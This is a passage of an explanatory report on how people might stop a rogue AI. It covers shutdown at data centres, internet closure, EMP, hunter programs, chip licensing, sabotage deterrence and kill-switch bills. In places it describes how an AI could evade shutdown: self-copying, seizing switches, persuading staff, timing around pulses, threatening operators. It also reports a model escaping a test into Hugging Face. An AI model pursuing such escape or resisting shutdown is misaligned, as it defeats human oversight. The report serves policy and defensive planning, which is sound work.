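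Of the conditions that helped weaker sides, an opponent willing to leave is the one people are least likely to have against a machine. A machine has no voters to tire of the war and no conscripts to mutiny, and if it wants the same power stations and land that people need, it has no home to return to. Its position would then be closer to that of the Rhodesian settlers than to that of the United States in Vietnam. Inflicting losses on it would drive it off only if it valued those resources little or could get most of what it wanted elsewhere. Mack's argument applies more directly to the machine's human backers. A company running a dangerous system for profit has limited stakes and can give up, and people can raise its costs through politics.

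No war in these studies tests what happens when one side plans far better than the other. North Vietnam's generals understood American tactics well enough to counter them, and American commanders understood the guerrillas well enough to devise the Phoenix programme. In the colonial wars of the nineteenth century, the great powers had much better weapons and organisation, and they won about four in five of the insurgencies. Those wars are only a loose guide because the gap was not in intelligence, but they give no reason to think that refusing open battle works against every opponent, however large its advantage.

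Time helped the insurgents because their opponents lost patience first. In a conflict with a machine, delay would favour whichever side was growing stronger. People would gain from delay if they were finding the machine's copies or rebuilding essential services to run without the machine. A machine that was adding computers each month would gain instead, and could fight less and wait, as North Vietnam did in 1969.

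## Cutting power, closing networks and destroying hardware

An AI system stops when the computers running it lose electricity. It also needs chips to run on and a network to affect anything outside its own building. People can attack all three, and how hard that is depends mainly on how many sites the system runs at and who owns them.

### One operator, one site

An AI is easiest to stop when a company runs it in a single building that the company controls. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, has said that stopping an AI there could be trivially easy, because the staff can pull a plug, cut the building's power or block its internet connection. They don't need another company's agreement, and they lose only whatever else was running in the building.

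Stopping an AI agent, a program that uses a model to carry out tasks, takes more care because its parts may run in different places. The model runs in a data centre, while a small program elsewhere sends it the task and acts on its replies. If one company's model stops answering, the small program can switch to another company's. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised in August 2026 that emergency controls may need to cut the links between agents and the computers running their models, according to Gulf News' *AI's kill switch*. Cutting the links doesn't undo what the agent has already done. If it has sent a payment instruction, someone still has to check whether the payment went through.

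Backup equipment can also defeat a hurried shutdown. Large data centres have systems that save workloads in an outage, as The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch, and why is it hard to build* (2026) points out. An operator who wants the AI to stay off has to disable these systems too, and check that another site doesn't take over the work.

A system could survive a local shutdown by copying itself elsewhere beforehand, taking control of the switches, or persuading staff not to use them. The operator can make the first two much harder by keeping the power controls and other computers off any network the system can reach. A system isolated this way is almost as easy to switch off as Stockfish, however well it plans.

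### Agents on other people's machines

Hussein Abbass, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales in Canberra, divides AI systems into three levels of complexity. NDTV's *Can We Shut Down AI?* reports that he considers an emergency shutdown "theoretically and practically possible" at the first level, where the system is centralised and its operator controls all of it. Stopping everything is much more difficult at the other two levels, which he calls decentralised, because people have given AI programs permission to act on other software, files, machines or even whole systems.

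Shutting down an AI gets harder partly because more owners have to act. An agent with access to a customer's records and accounts can start processes that the agent's maker cannot halt. A program that copies itself onto strangers' computers is even harder to stop, because nobody may know which computers to check. Nicolas Papernot, a computer security specialist at the University of Toronto, told NDTV that if an AI spread a worm (malicious software that copies itself), people would have to stop all the copies at the same time, "device by device by device".

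People would have to remove every copy of a worm at the same time, because any copy they missed could make more. Suppose a worm has 1,000 copies, people remove 40 per cent of them each day, and every remaining copy then makes one new copy. The 600 survivors become 1,200, so the worm grows. People would have to remove more than half the copies each day to shrink it. If they removed 60 per cent, it would take about a month to reach the last copy.

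A powerful AI model is easier to find than an ordinary worm, since few computers have the chips to run it. But the copies that spread to strangers' computers could be small programs that call a model running elsewhere. People could then disable them all by finding and stopping that model, unless the programs could call another one.

Jason Rebholz, who runs a company that helps businesses keep track of their agents, thinks a universal kill switch is almost impossible today. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, he compares it to shutting down the internet globally. He advises companies to control the agents they run and to keep other people's agents out. Another security executive, Brian Trzupek of DigiCert, suggests that companies list every agent, give each its own identity and limit what that identity can reach, so that they can withdraw its access. If many owners did this,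 they could block a spreading AI from nearly all systems, but it could still use computers whose owners had not taken these steps.

### RAND's worst case

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND paper, Vermeer (2025) examines what a government could do once local switches could no longer stop an AI. He assumes that the AI has spread around the world, or soon will, and poses an imminent and catastrophic threat to people and to the American government. He also supposes that it might control important systems and be able to keep running without human maintenance.

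He considers only measures that the United States could take alone, at short notice and with global effect. This rules out cutting power to data centres and isolating parts of a network, which are local measures, and any attempt to deter or persuade the AI. He also leaves out high-powered microwave weapons and strikes on power stations and data centres, because a quick first look suggested they would be hard to extend worldwide. That leaves electromagnetic pulses, a global internet shutdown and AI tools built to fight the rogue AI.

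### Electromagnetic pulse

A nuclear weapon exploded at the edge of space sends out a pulse that induces high voltages in wires on the ground. Vermeer concentrates on the first, very fast part of the pulse, which does the most damage to electronics. At its standard peak strength of 50,000 volts per metre, it would induce 500 volts in a one-centimetre antenna, which could destroy small components connected to it, and longer wires pick up more energy.

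A nuclear weapon's electromagnetic pulse reaches the ground at peak strength only if the weapon explodes less than about 100 kilometres up. The pulse then covers more than a million square kilometres, but most of that area receives less than half the peak. Only about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of Iceland, receives more than three-quarters of it. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States at that strength would take 50 to 100 detonations. Covering a tenth of the world's 150 million square kilometres of land would take about 150.

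Buildings weaken the pulse. Metal siding without windows cuts its strength to a tenth, which would leave 50 volts in the same antenna. Masonry and concrete give less protection, but still a significant amount. Many devices also have some protection against static electricity, which helps against the pulse. Vermeer thinks the large computing centres that a government would most want to hit may be especially well shielded. He doubts that anyone could know the real effect without setting off a pulse.

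The detonations could not all happen at once, because each pulse depends on the upper atmosphere, which needs time to recover from the previous explosion, and nobody knows how long that takes. Since the damage depends partly on whether a device is switched on, an AI that detected the first explosion might turn off some of its equipment before the next one and restart it later.

A slower part of the pulse could wreck the electricity grid. That might do more to stop an AI than the damage to its chips, but hospitals and water pumps need the grid too. Vermeer argues that a pulse would be a viable response only if all of the following were true:

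- it damaged or disrupted enough electronics in real conditions;
- the United States had enough suitable weapons and could deliver them;
- it hurt the AI's ability to pursue its aims more than it hurt people's ability to survive and fight back;
- other nuclear powers did not retaliate.

He thinks it extremely unlikely that all four would hold, especially if the pulse had to work worldwide. An AI with shielded robots or stored backups might recover while people were still without power. Without convincing warnings, other governments would see what looked exactly like the start of a nuclear attack.

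The comparison between harm to the AI and harm to people depends heavily on Vermeer's assumption that the AI can manage without human maintenance. An AI that still needed people to repair power stations would lose a great deal if the grid collapsed. But an AI at that stage would be easier to stop by other means. Vermeer says that where people can identify specific targets, they would do better to cut the power to a group of data centres or a region.

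### Closing the internet

A global internet shutdown would aim to keep a rogue AI from copying itself further and to stop its existing copies from working together. Vermeer examines three ways to carry out such a shutdown.

One way to shut down the internet is to disrupt routing. The internet consists of about 200,000 separately run networks, which tell one another which addresses they can reach. A small number of very large networks, called Tier 1 providers, form the backbone. If all of them withdrew their announcements of reachable addresses at once, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. They could prolong the outage by also ignoring withdrawals from neighbouring networks, as happened by accident in a major outage in 2020.

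The American government would need control of nearly all the Tier 1 providers at once. Many are foreign, and no published list of them exists. Monitoring systems would notice the disruption and might reverse it automatically. An attacker could instead forge or revoke the digital certificates that some networks use to check routing announcements, by coercing or hacking the organisations that manage them. But too few networks use the certificates for this to have a wide effect. In a 2022 survey of operators who had signed up to a routing security scheme, only 15 per cent had reviewed or tested an early version of the software.

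A government could also attack the domain name system, which translates names such as example.com into the numerical addresses that computers use. The top level of the system consists of 13 root servers, with nearly 2,000 copies around the world. Twelve organisations run them, nine with headquarters in the United States and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Vermeer thinks this may be the more practical target because so many of the operators are based in the United States or allied countries.

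Disabling the root servers of the domain name system would take time to have an effect, since other servers store the root information, but most lookups would probably fail after a day. Typing a name into a browser would then no longer bring up the site. Vermeer calls the system "a solution to a human problem", and a program that had saved the numerical addresses could carry on as before.

The remaining method is to disconnect the equipment. Networks pass traffic to one another in buildings called internet exchange points, and undersea cables carry more than 99 per cent of traffic between continents. One count lists more than 1,500 active exchanges, and more than 600 cables are in use or planned. Disconnecting them all would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites and near-unanimous international agreement.

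Traffic is much more concentrated than these totals suggest. By one estimate, 50 to 70 per cent of all internet traffic in 2016 passed through data centres in Loudoun County, Virginia. Vermeer thinks that disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. Satellites, private cables and direct links between large companies would still work.

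These leftover connections would be slower, which would hinder copying an AI more than coordinating its existing copies. Suppose a model's files take up one terabyte. A link of 10 gigabits per second can move them in about 13 minutes, while a link of 10 megabits per second takes more than nine days. The slower link can still send a page of instructions in a few thousandths of a second. So cutting the main cables could keep a large AI from spreading quickly without preventing its existing copies from agreeing on a plan.

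A shutdown would also leave those copies running, and people would have to organise finding and removing them without the internet. The earlier example of 1,000 copies shows how this drawback interacts with the benefit of slower copying. In the table, closing the network cuts the rate at which each remaining copy makes new ones from one a day to one every ten days.

| Situation | Copies removed each day | Copies after 30 days |
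|---|---|---|
| Network open | 40% | About 237,000 |
| Network closed, removal continues as before | 40% | None; the last goes after about 17 days |
| Network closed, removal slows because people cannot coordinate | 10% | About 740 |

Closing the network is very effective in this example if the people doing the removal can communicate without it, but otherwise achieves little. Radio links, engineers who already know their instructions and paper lists of data centres could therefore matter as much as the ability to cut cables. The shutdown would also interrupt payments, traffic control and the systems that run factories and power stations, so people could not sustain it for long without preparation.

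Vermeer doubts that any of the three methods would work against a very capable AI, which might find new routes through networks it controlled. No experiment supports or refutes this. But the internet's redundancy is well documented, and it would help even an AI with no special skill at routing.

### Programs that hunt the AI

The AI tools in Vermeer's paper would have to spread across computers as the rogue AI does. His colleague Edward Geist suggested "digital vermin", programs that copy themselves onto any machine the rogue AI might use and fill that machine's processors with useless work. Vermeer also considers a hunter/killer AI, which would find copies of the rogue AI and delete them.

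Both would have to break into computers and establish themselves there. Vermeer thinks it reasonable to assume that people could build software that does this, since the emergency would arise only if somebody had already built a rogue AI that could.

The hunter would have an important advantage because its makers could give it whole data centres to run on, while the rogue AI might have to steal computing power from scattered devices whose defenders were trying to keep it out. Barak and Edelman hope for this kind of contest, in which people's AI systems and resources outmatch those of a machine working alone. But Vermeer sees a conflict between making the hunter strong enough to win and keeping it under human control. A hunter restricted by its makers may lose to a rogue AI without restrictions, but if they remove the restrictions, people may have two systems they cannot stop.

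An off switch for the digital vermin has a similar problem because the rogue AI could find and use it, so Vermeer treats the switch as desirable but optional.

He suggests using the responses in layers, for example by sending out the hunters, then closing the internet to limit the AI's spread, and keeping the electromagnetic pulse as a last resort. The order would matter because hunters that depended on the internet would have to reach their targets before it closed, and a pulse that destroyed data centres would destroy the hunters' computers along with the rogue AI's.

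Vermeer draws three conclusions. First, existing technical tools may not work against a rogue AI that has spread around the world. AI tools look more promising than the others but are highly speculative. Second, governments could widen their options by coordinating and planning before a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes exercises in which RAND has begun to rehearse this. Third, preventing the crisis matters most because the available responses are so poor.

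These conclusions come from a preliminary analysis, without simulations or trials of the responses. They apply to an AI that people failed to stop earlier and to a government acting alone in a hurry. Skeptics can fairly object that the paper leaves out the response they usually have in mind, cutting power to the buildings where the AI runs. That response depends on whether there are few enough buildings to manage and whether people know which ones they are.

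### Who controls the chips

An AI can copy its software in minutes, but making more chips takes factories and specialised firms, of which there are few. Researchers working with the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk described AI computing hardware as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable", and its supply chain as extremely concentrated. HotHardware's 2024 report on their proposal, *Scientists Propose An AI Kill Switch In Case Things Go Disastrously Wrong*, named Nvidia, AMD and Intel as the main suppliers. Much of the production is in Taiwan.

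A government with influence over these companies can block chip sales to a customer, and the United States already restricts sales to China. Such restrictions limit how fast an AI project can grow but don't affect chips already in use. An AI that controlled 10,000 chips before a ban would lose them only as they wore out.

The Cambridge group considered building a switch into each chip so that a regulator could control it after its sale. The regulator could shut the chip down remotely, or the chip could need a digital licence that the regulator renewed periodically. Tampering with the chip might also disable it.

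Unlike cutting the power, letting a chip's licence expire stops the chip without anyone having to act. If licences lasted a week, a regulator who stopped renewing them would shut down every licensed chip within seven days, without knowing where the chips were. People would lose this advantage if the AI could forge a renewal, get the regulator's staff to grant one, or move to older chips without a licence requirement. HotHardware notes that this shutdown mechanism would be a tempting target for hackers, and that repressive governments could use it to stop projects they disliked.

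Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, compare AI chips to uranium, which governments track to keep nuclear weapons from spreading. They want governments to monitor chip shipments, keep inventories and require features that reveal a chip's location. They also want the United States to manufacture more of its own AI chips, because a crisis over Taiwan could interrupt the supply. If other countries do the same, chip supplies will be safer from war, but more governments will have to agree before the supply can be cut off.

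### Data centres under attack

In March 2026, after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones damaged three data centres belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing arm. They hit two in the United Arab Emirates directly and struck close to one in Bahrain. The Indian Express' *Iran strikes AWS infra* describes this as one of the first direct military hits on a major cloud company's data centre. After the first strike started a fire, the authorities cut power to the building, and the services that depended on it failed.

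The damage was worse than the first reports suggested. AWS initially estimated that restoring power and connections would take at least a day, according to The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (2026). Firefighting water had added to the structural damage. At the time, several large banks in the Emirates had trouble with their apps and phone services, though it was unclear whether the strikes were the cause. Reuters later reported, citing a person familiar with the situation, that the outages had affected some banking operations.

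Cloud companies divide each region into availability zones, each made up of one or more data centres, so that if one zone fails the others can take over. In April a second zone in Bahrain went down, which took the whole region offline. In September, AWS announced that it could not recover any data customers had stored only in Bahrain, or only in one of the three zones in the Emirates. Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*, adds that AWS was still working on the other two Emirati zones and would give its next update on Bahrain in early 2027.

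Physical attacks can permanently destroy data and computing power, even when a wealthy owner spends six months trying to recover them. But AWS began advising its Bahrain customers to move after the first zone was damaged in March, and most did so before the region went offline, according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*.

An AI able to move its own files could have used the same warning to do so, and would not have needed a month. Its operators could make that harder by blocking large transfers before anyone cut the power, though AWS had good reason not to block its customers' transfers. The Iranian strikes were also not an attempt to erase a particular program. Attackers trying to do that would need to know where every copy was, and would try to hit all those sites at once.

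### Threatening sabotage

AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang want to use the vulnerability of data centres before a dangerous AI exists. They expect states to see a rival's attempt to build a superhuman AI as a threat to their survival, whether the rival controls the result or loses control of it. Each state may therefore threaten to sabotage its rival's project, starting with covert operations that spoil a model's training and going as far as strikes on data centres.

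They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers avoid attacking each other because both would be destroyed. They believe sabotage is easy enough that the AI superpowers are already in this position. To keep it stable, they propose that governments make clear in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see some of what happens inside them.

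The threat is aimed at governments, which are easier to deter than a machine because they have economies and populations to lose. But a government has to be able to tell when a rival's project has become dangerous.

The rule for when a machine would risk a takeover can also show how much a government's decision to seek dominance through AI depends on whether rivals would detect and stop the project. Suppose the government values the present balance of power at 40, dominance at 100, and having its project wrecked by a rival at 20. It gains by going ahead only if its chance of finishing is above (40 − 20) ÷ (100 − 20), or 25 per cent. If rivals would detect and stop nine such projects in ten, its chance is 10 per cent and it holds back. If they would miss half, its chance is 50 per cent and it goes ahead, however destructive their weapons are.

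Most of the criticism concerns whether a government can see a rival's project clearly and stop it in time. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that rival projects are harder to observe than Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge. Satellites can show a new data centre, but not whether the engineers inside have found a much better way to train a model. A government that overestimated a rival's progress might attack a harmless project, and one that underestimated it might wait too long.

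*Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, points to an assumption that this proposal shares with an earlier one of his. In 2023 he called for an international ban on the most advanced AI development and said that participating countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. His strike would enforce an agreement, while Hendrycks and colleagues rely on rivals threatening each other. Both proposals work only if outsiders can detect a stage of progress at which an attack would still prevent smarter-than-human AI.

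Wildeford argues in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the framework as a whole would probably fail. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to critics that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned a lead in AI into a permanent advantage. They argue that capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, and that the right measures could turn this impulse into more stable deterrence. This is a good reason to prepare for such threats, but it does not show that a state would notice the danger in time, or that wrecking one site would stop a project whose researchers and saved models were elsewhere.

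The owners of data centres also have reasons to make them harder to attack. Since the Iranian strikes, the Emirates have been revising their plans for a major AI data centre project, and are considering spreading it over several sites and building underground or blast-resistant facilities. These changes would help protect the computing that banks and hospitals rely on in another war, but they would also protect an AI running there from a government that wanted to destroy it, and make it harder for outsiders to see what the computers were doing.

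## Passing laws and refusing to take part

Destroying a data centre stops only the computers inside it. A law depends on people obeying it, but it can cover every data centre in a country and stay in force for years. It also brings more people into the contest.

### Bringing in the crowd

The American political scientist E. E. Schattschneider argued in *The Semisovereign People* (1960) that the outcome of a conflict depends on how far the audience gets involved, which is why the losing side wants to bring more people in. His opening example is a scuffle between a soldier and a policeman in a Harlem hotel in 1943. Once news of it had spread and crowds had gathered, it hardly mattered which man was the better fighter. The riot that followed injured about 400 people.

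The side winning a private conflict has reason to keep it private, while the losing side gains by drawing in bystanders until the balance shifts. A tenant who can't win an argument with a landlord can go to court or to the newspapers, where the landlord's money may count for less.

In November 2026, American voters passed more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centres, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). In one exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.

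Schattschneider also saw that politicians can shrink a conflict by moving it to another level of government. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill on the most advanced AI models, would do this by barring American states from placing new requirements on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that one sponsor, Lori Trahan, now wants to let states keep stricter rules.

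A crowd has power over an AI company because the company needs customers, staff and planning permission. The crowd would have much less power over a machine that had escaped from the company and needed none of these. People also do not always join the weaker side. Millions may depend on an AI system, and some of them would oppose switching it off.

### Who could order a shutdown

By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law requiring AI companies to keep a kill switch. The table compares the main proposals with the position in Europe.

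| Measure | Who could order a shutdown | Against whom | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (US) | Secretary of Homeland Security | Large companies that sell access to the costliest models | In a House committee |
| FRONTIER Act (US) | Secretary of Commerce | Developers of the most advanced models, including for internal use | One sponsor, Lori Trahan, is revising it |
| AI Emergency Button Act (US) | The company itself | Its own advanced models | One senator blocked it in September; a House version followed |
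| Stop Rogue AI Act (US) | Nobody; organisations would get standards for blocking agents | Agents on their own networks | Introduced in September |
| California's executive order | Nobody yet | Developers of frontier models, if the law changes | Experts had until 16 November to make recommendations |
| EU Artificial Intelligence Act | European Commission, which can require a provider to withdraw a model | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market | In force |
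| United Kingdom | Nobody | None | Government rejected a kill switch |

The most detailed proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced in July. Companies would have to keep the ability to stop a model from running, cut off its users and shut it down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps only after finding that a "covered incident" had occurred and consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Covered incidents would include an AI sabotaging a lawful shutdown or hiding its actions from a monitoring system, and unintended conduct that killed at least ten people or did $100 million of damage.

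A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and would have to obey in the meantime. If the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail and the model would stay off. By contrast, the American AI Security Act, which two House members introduced in November, would make developers submit powerful models to the National Security Agency before release, but a developer could release its model if the government missed the deadline, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

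Defying an emergency order under the AI Kill Switch Act could cost a company $20 million a day. The bill covers companies that earned at least $500 million from a model in the previous year, and a company at that minimum would lose a year's revenue from the model in 25 days. A company earning $50 billion would lose about 15 per cent of its revenue if it defied the order all year. If its managers believed they were close to a decisive lead over their rivals, they might choose to pay, although the government could also take them to court.

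An order would stop a model but require the company to preserve its weights. Investigators could then study what went wrong, and officials could reverse a mistake. The company would also have to guard the weights for as long as they existed.

### The incident that the bill might miss

Lieu and Moran introduced their kill switch bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a security test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Their press release, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), presents it as a response to that incident. But the bill excludes anything that happens during structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others. The breach began in a test of an unreleased model, so Broadband Breakfast asks whether the bill would cover it.

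The bill covers an AI that pursues an unintended goal outside testing, and a court might decide that the test ended when the model left its sandbox. But the bill applies only to models that a company sells access to, and this limit is harder to overcome. It excludes a system that a company uses only for its own research, which could be its most capable one. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

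Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would leave the company to decide whether to switch off its AI. Kennedy tried to pass it in September by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Rand Paul objected, asking whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. Paul proposed a committee to study the risks, which Kennedy rejected as a delay. Paul's example is a weaker objection to Lieu's bill, which covers only models whose training used more than $100 million of computing.

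The Stop Rogue AI Act deals with AI agents already running on other people's networks. According to *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), a federal standards agency would tell organisations how to list the agents on their systems, check who built each one and withdraw its access. Federal agencies and contractors would have to follow these standards, but other organisations would not.

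### California, the EU and Britain

Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a bill in 2024 that would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to shut them down completely. On 18 September 2026 he ordered officials and outside experts to reconsider the idea. The order "does not immediately require" anyone to install a switch, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) reports that the experts would consider having an independent organisation regularly check that each switch works. Regular checks would matter because a company might not use its switch until an emergency.

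The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 lets the European Commission require the provider of a general-purpose model, such as the ones behind chatbots, to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine providers that refuse, up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. American and Chinese companies that sell in Europe must also comply. But withdrawing a model from Europe leaves it running elsewhere, and the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market.

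British ministers decided against a shutdown switch for AI. Lord Clement-Jones had complained in September that the security services and regulators had no specific power to compel a shutdown. When members of Parliament asked for a legal power to shut AI down in an emergency, the Cabinet Office answered that it "cannot simply turn AI off", because somebody could develop and host the same model in another country. TechRadar's *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, who also thinks that a switch in one country would give little protection.

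The Cabinet Office's reply is a good reason not to rely on a British switch alone, but a weaker argument against having one. Officials could still use the switch to shut down a model running in Britain, or to cut off a model's access to British hospitals and banks while engineers fixed the vulnerability it was exploiting.

The argument applies less to the United States, where many of the leading developers are based. In June 2026 the American government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models, according to Tom's Hardware. Anthropic suspended access for everyone and restored it on 1 July. Because the government had authority over the developer, it could use a law that Congress had written for other purposes to take the models away from users around the world. The restriction worked because Anthropic obeyed and still controlled the models.

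### Objections to the switch

Some critics think lawmakers are solving the wrong problem. Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates told NBC News that AI systems do not yet "autonomously grab computers" in a way that prevents people from shutting them down. *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) reports that Gates would prefer mandatory monitoring. If Gates is right, now is a good time to install a switch, since a company can build and test one most easily while its AI cannot resist. An operator also needs both monitoring and a switch, to notice a problem and then stop it.

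A shutdown switch required by law could become a target, just as one built into a chip could. A critic of the bill told Computer Weekly that attackers might steal a shutdown button, fake the order to press it or hold it for ransom. Companies could require several people to approve a shutdown, but each extra approval takes time and gives a machine another person to persuade or impersonate. The government's power to reverse an order would limit the damage from a false one, but a hospital could still lose a service it needed before the order was reversed.

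The same critic said that criminals could run open or foreign copies beyond the reach of any American order. The developer of an open model has published its weights, so anyone can download and run it. A law can stop the developer from publishing new models, but nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded.

People also disagree about who should control the switch. Lieu's bill would give control to the sitting administration. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* calls this "the catch". The worry that governments would abuse switches in chips applies here too. Kennedy's approach avoids this problem by trusting the company to decide, but the company loses income whenever it shuts its model down. Lieu's bill requires the Secretary to report each order to Congress and lets the company appeal to a federal court, though the model could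 stay off for weeks before the judges ruled.

Supporters answer that a legal duty would help the companies. Mark Beall, of the AI Policy Network, compares a kill switch to a car's brakes, which let people drive fast. A law also removes a disadvantage for careful companies, because their rivals have to pay for a working switch too.

### What experts expected of the law

Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, asked 24 experts in the United States to rate 11 kinds of legal and policy measure. They used the Delphi method, in which a panel answers questions over several rounds and can revise its answers after seeing the group's. The experts rated incentives to find and disclose risks, and voluntary safety standards, as the most promising. They rated mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions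 on particular actors lowest. Over the three rounds, they became more doubtful that most of the measures were feasible, and they thought comprehensive federal action unlikely within five to ten years.

RAND published the study in March 2026, but the panel had answered in January and February 2025, well before the Hugging Face breach and the bills that followed it. The politics have changed since then. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported in September that senators might not even introduce a joint bill before the election. Democrats then won both chambers, and Lieu wants Congress to pass his bill before the new members arrive in January. President Trump had promised to become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority. The experts' pessimism about Congress has held up so far. Their ratings reflect what 24 people thought would work, and they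 remain untested because no country has used a kill-switch law in an emergency.

### Refusing to build

People can also refuse to build a dangerous system. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would make this refusal law. It would permanently ban AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new regulator had set safety rules, and direct the United States to seek international agreements.

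International agreements matter because refusing to build fails if one capable developer goes ahead. Suppose ten developers could build a dangerous system, and each has an independent 90 per cent chance of holding back each year. The chance that all ten hold back for one year is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. Over five years, it falls to about half a per cent.

A treaty with inspections could make each developer more likely to hold back, since each would know that the others were holding back and would expect a penalty for cheating. Chip controls could reduce the number of developers able to build the system. The table shows the effect of each measure, assuming that a treaty raises each developer's probability of holding back to 0.99 and that chip controls leave three capable developers.

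| Situation | Capable developers | Chance that each holds back for a year | All hold back for one year | All hold back for five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 10 | 0.90 | 35% | 0.5% |
| Treaty | 10 | 0.99 | 90% | 61% |
| Chip controls | 3 | 0.90 | 73% | 21% |
| Both | 3 | 0.99 | 97% | 86% |

In this example, the treaty does more than the chip controls. But a treaty needs the agreement of even the most reluctant developer. If nine developers each hold back with probability 0.99 and the tenth with probability 0.3, the chance that all ten do so is 27 per cent. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google's AI laboratory publicly agreed that the industry should slow down, The Indian Express reported. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells them chips, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed.

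Real developers also watch one another, so their decisions are not independent. If they all held back or all went ahead together, the chance of restraint would be 90 per cent however many there were. But one developer's breach could also lead others to follow and set off a race. Inspections help partly because they let developers see when others are holding back, as well as when they are cheating.

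Chip controls work only while the governments that impose them are willing to maintain them. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May the American government had approved sales of nearly 880,000 chips from Nvidia and AMD to Chinese buyers. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted shipments of the main model. In November the government moved to close a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres.

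### Refusing to buy, connect or bargain

Some refusals succeed without everyone taking part. Suppose a company has ten equally large customers and would have to abandon a product if eight of them left. If each independently has a 0.9 probability of leaving, at least eight leave 93 per cent of the time. The ten developers had only a 35 per cent chance of success because a single exception was enough to defeat their refusal. However, investors may cover a company's losses for years, and a rogue AI running on stolen computers has no customers to lose.

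Governments are large customers, and one decision not to buy a product can cover many offices. The CHINA FIREWALL Act, which two House members introduced in October, would keep Chinese open models off federal devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them. It would protect those agencies but would not affect anyone else who uses the models.

Refusing to connect an AI to a network is easier still, because the owner benefits whatever other people do. A hospital that keeps agents away from its drug pumps protects them even if every other hospital lets agents in. Jim Sherlock, a security executive quoted by IT Brew, recommends giving agents credentials that expire after a set time. Like an expiring chip licence, these credentials cut off the agent's access unless someone renews them.

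People can also refuse to bargain. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that a threat cannot influence someone who never receives it. If an AI threatened to cut off a city's power unless its owners left it running, a policy of never giving in would remove its reason to make the threat. The policy would not help if the AI gained something from cutting the power itself. It would also have to bind everyone the AI could reach, since one frightened technician could agree to keep the AI running.

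Eliezer Yudkowsky tested a related problem in 2002. He played an AI in text conversations with volunteer gatekeepers, who could win simply by refusing to let it out. He reported that two volunteers who had been confident of refusing gave in. He never published the conversations, and the gatekeepers had little at stake, so the result is weak evidence about real operators. Still, it suggests giving the person who holds the switch no reason to talk to the machine.

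### How dependence raises the price

Each of these refusals is more disruptive once people rely on the system. Nicolas Papernot, whom NDTV quoted on the difficulty of stopping a worm, also warned about cutting off computing power to stop a dangerous use of AI. As businesses and public institutions automate more of their work, he said, "all of those other legitimate functions will also grind to a stop".

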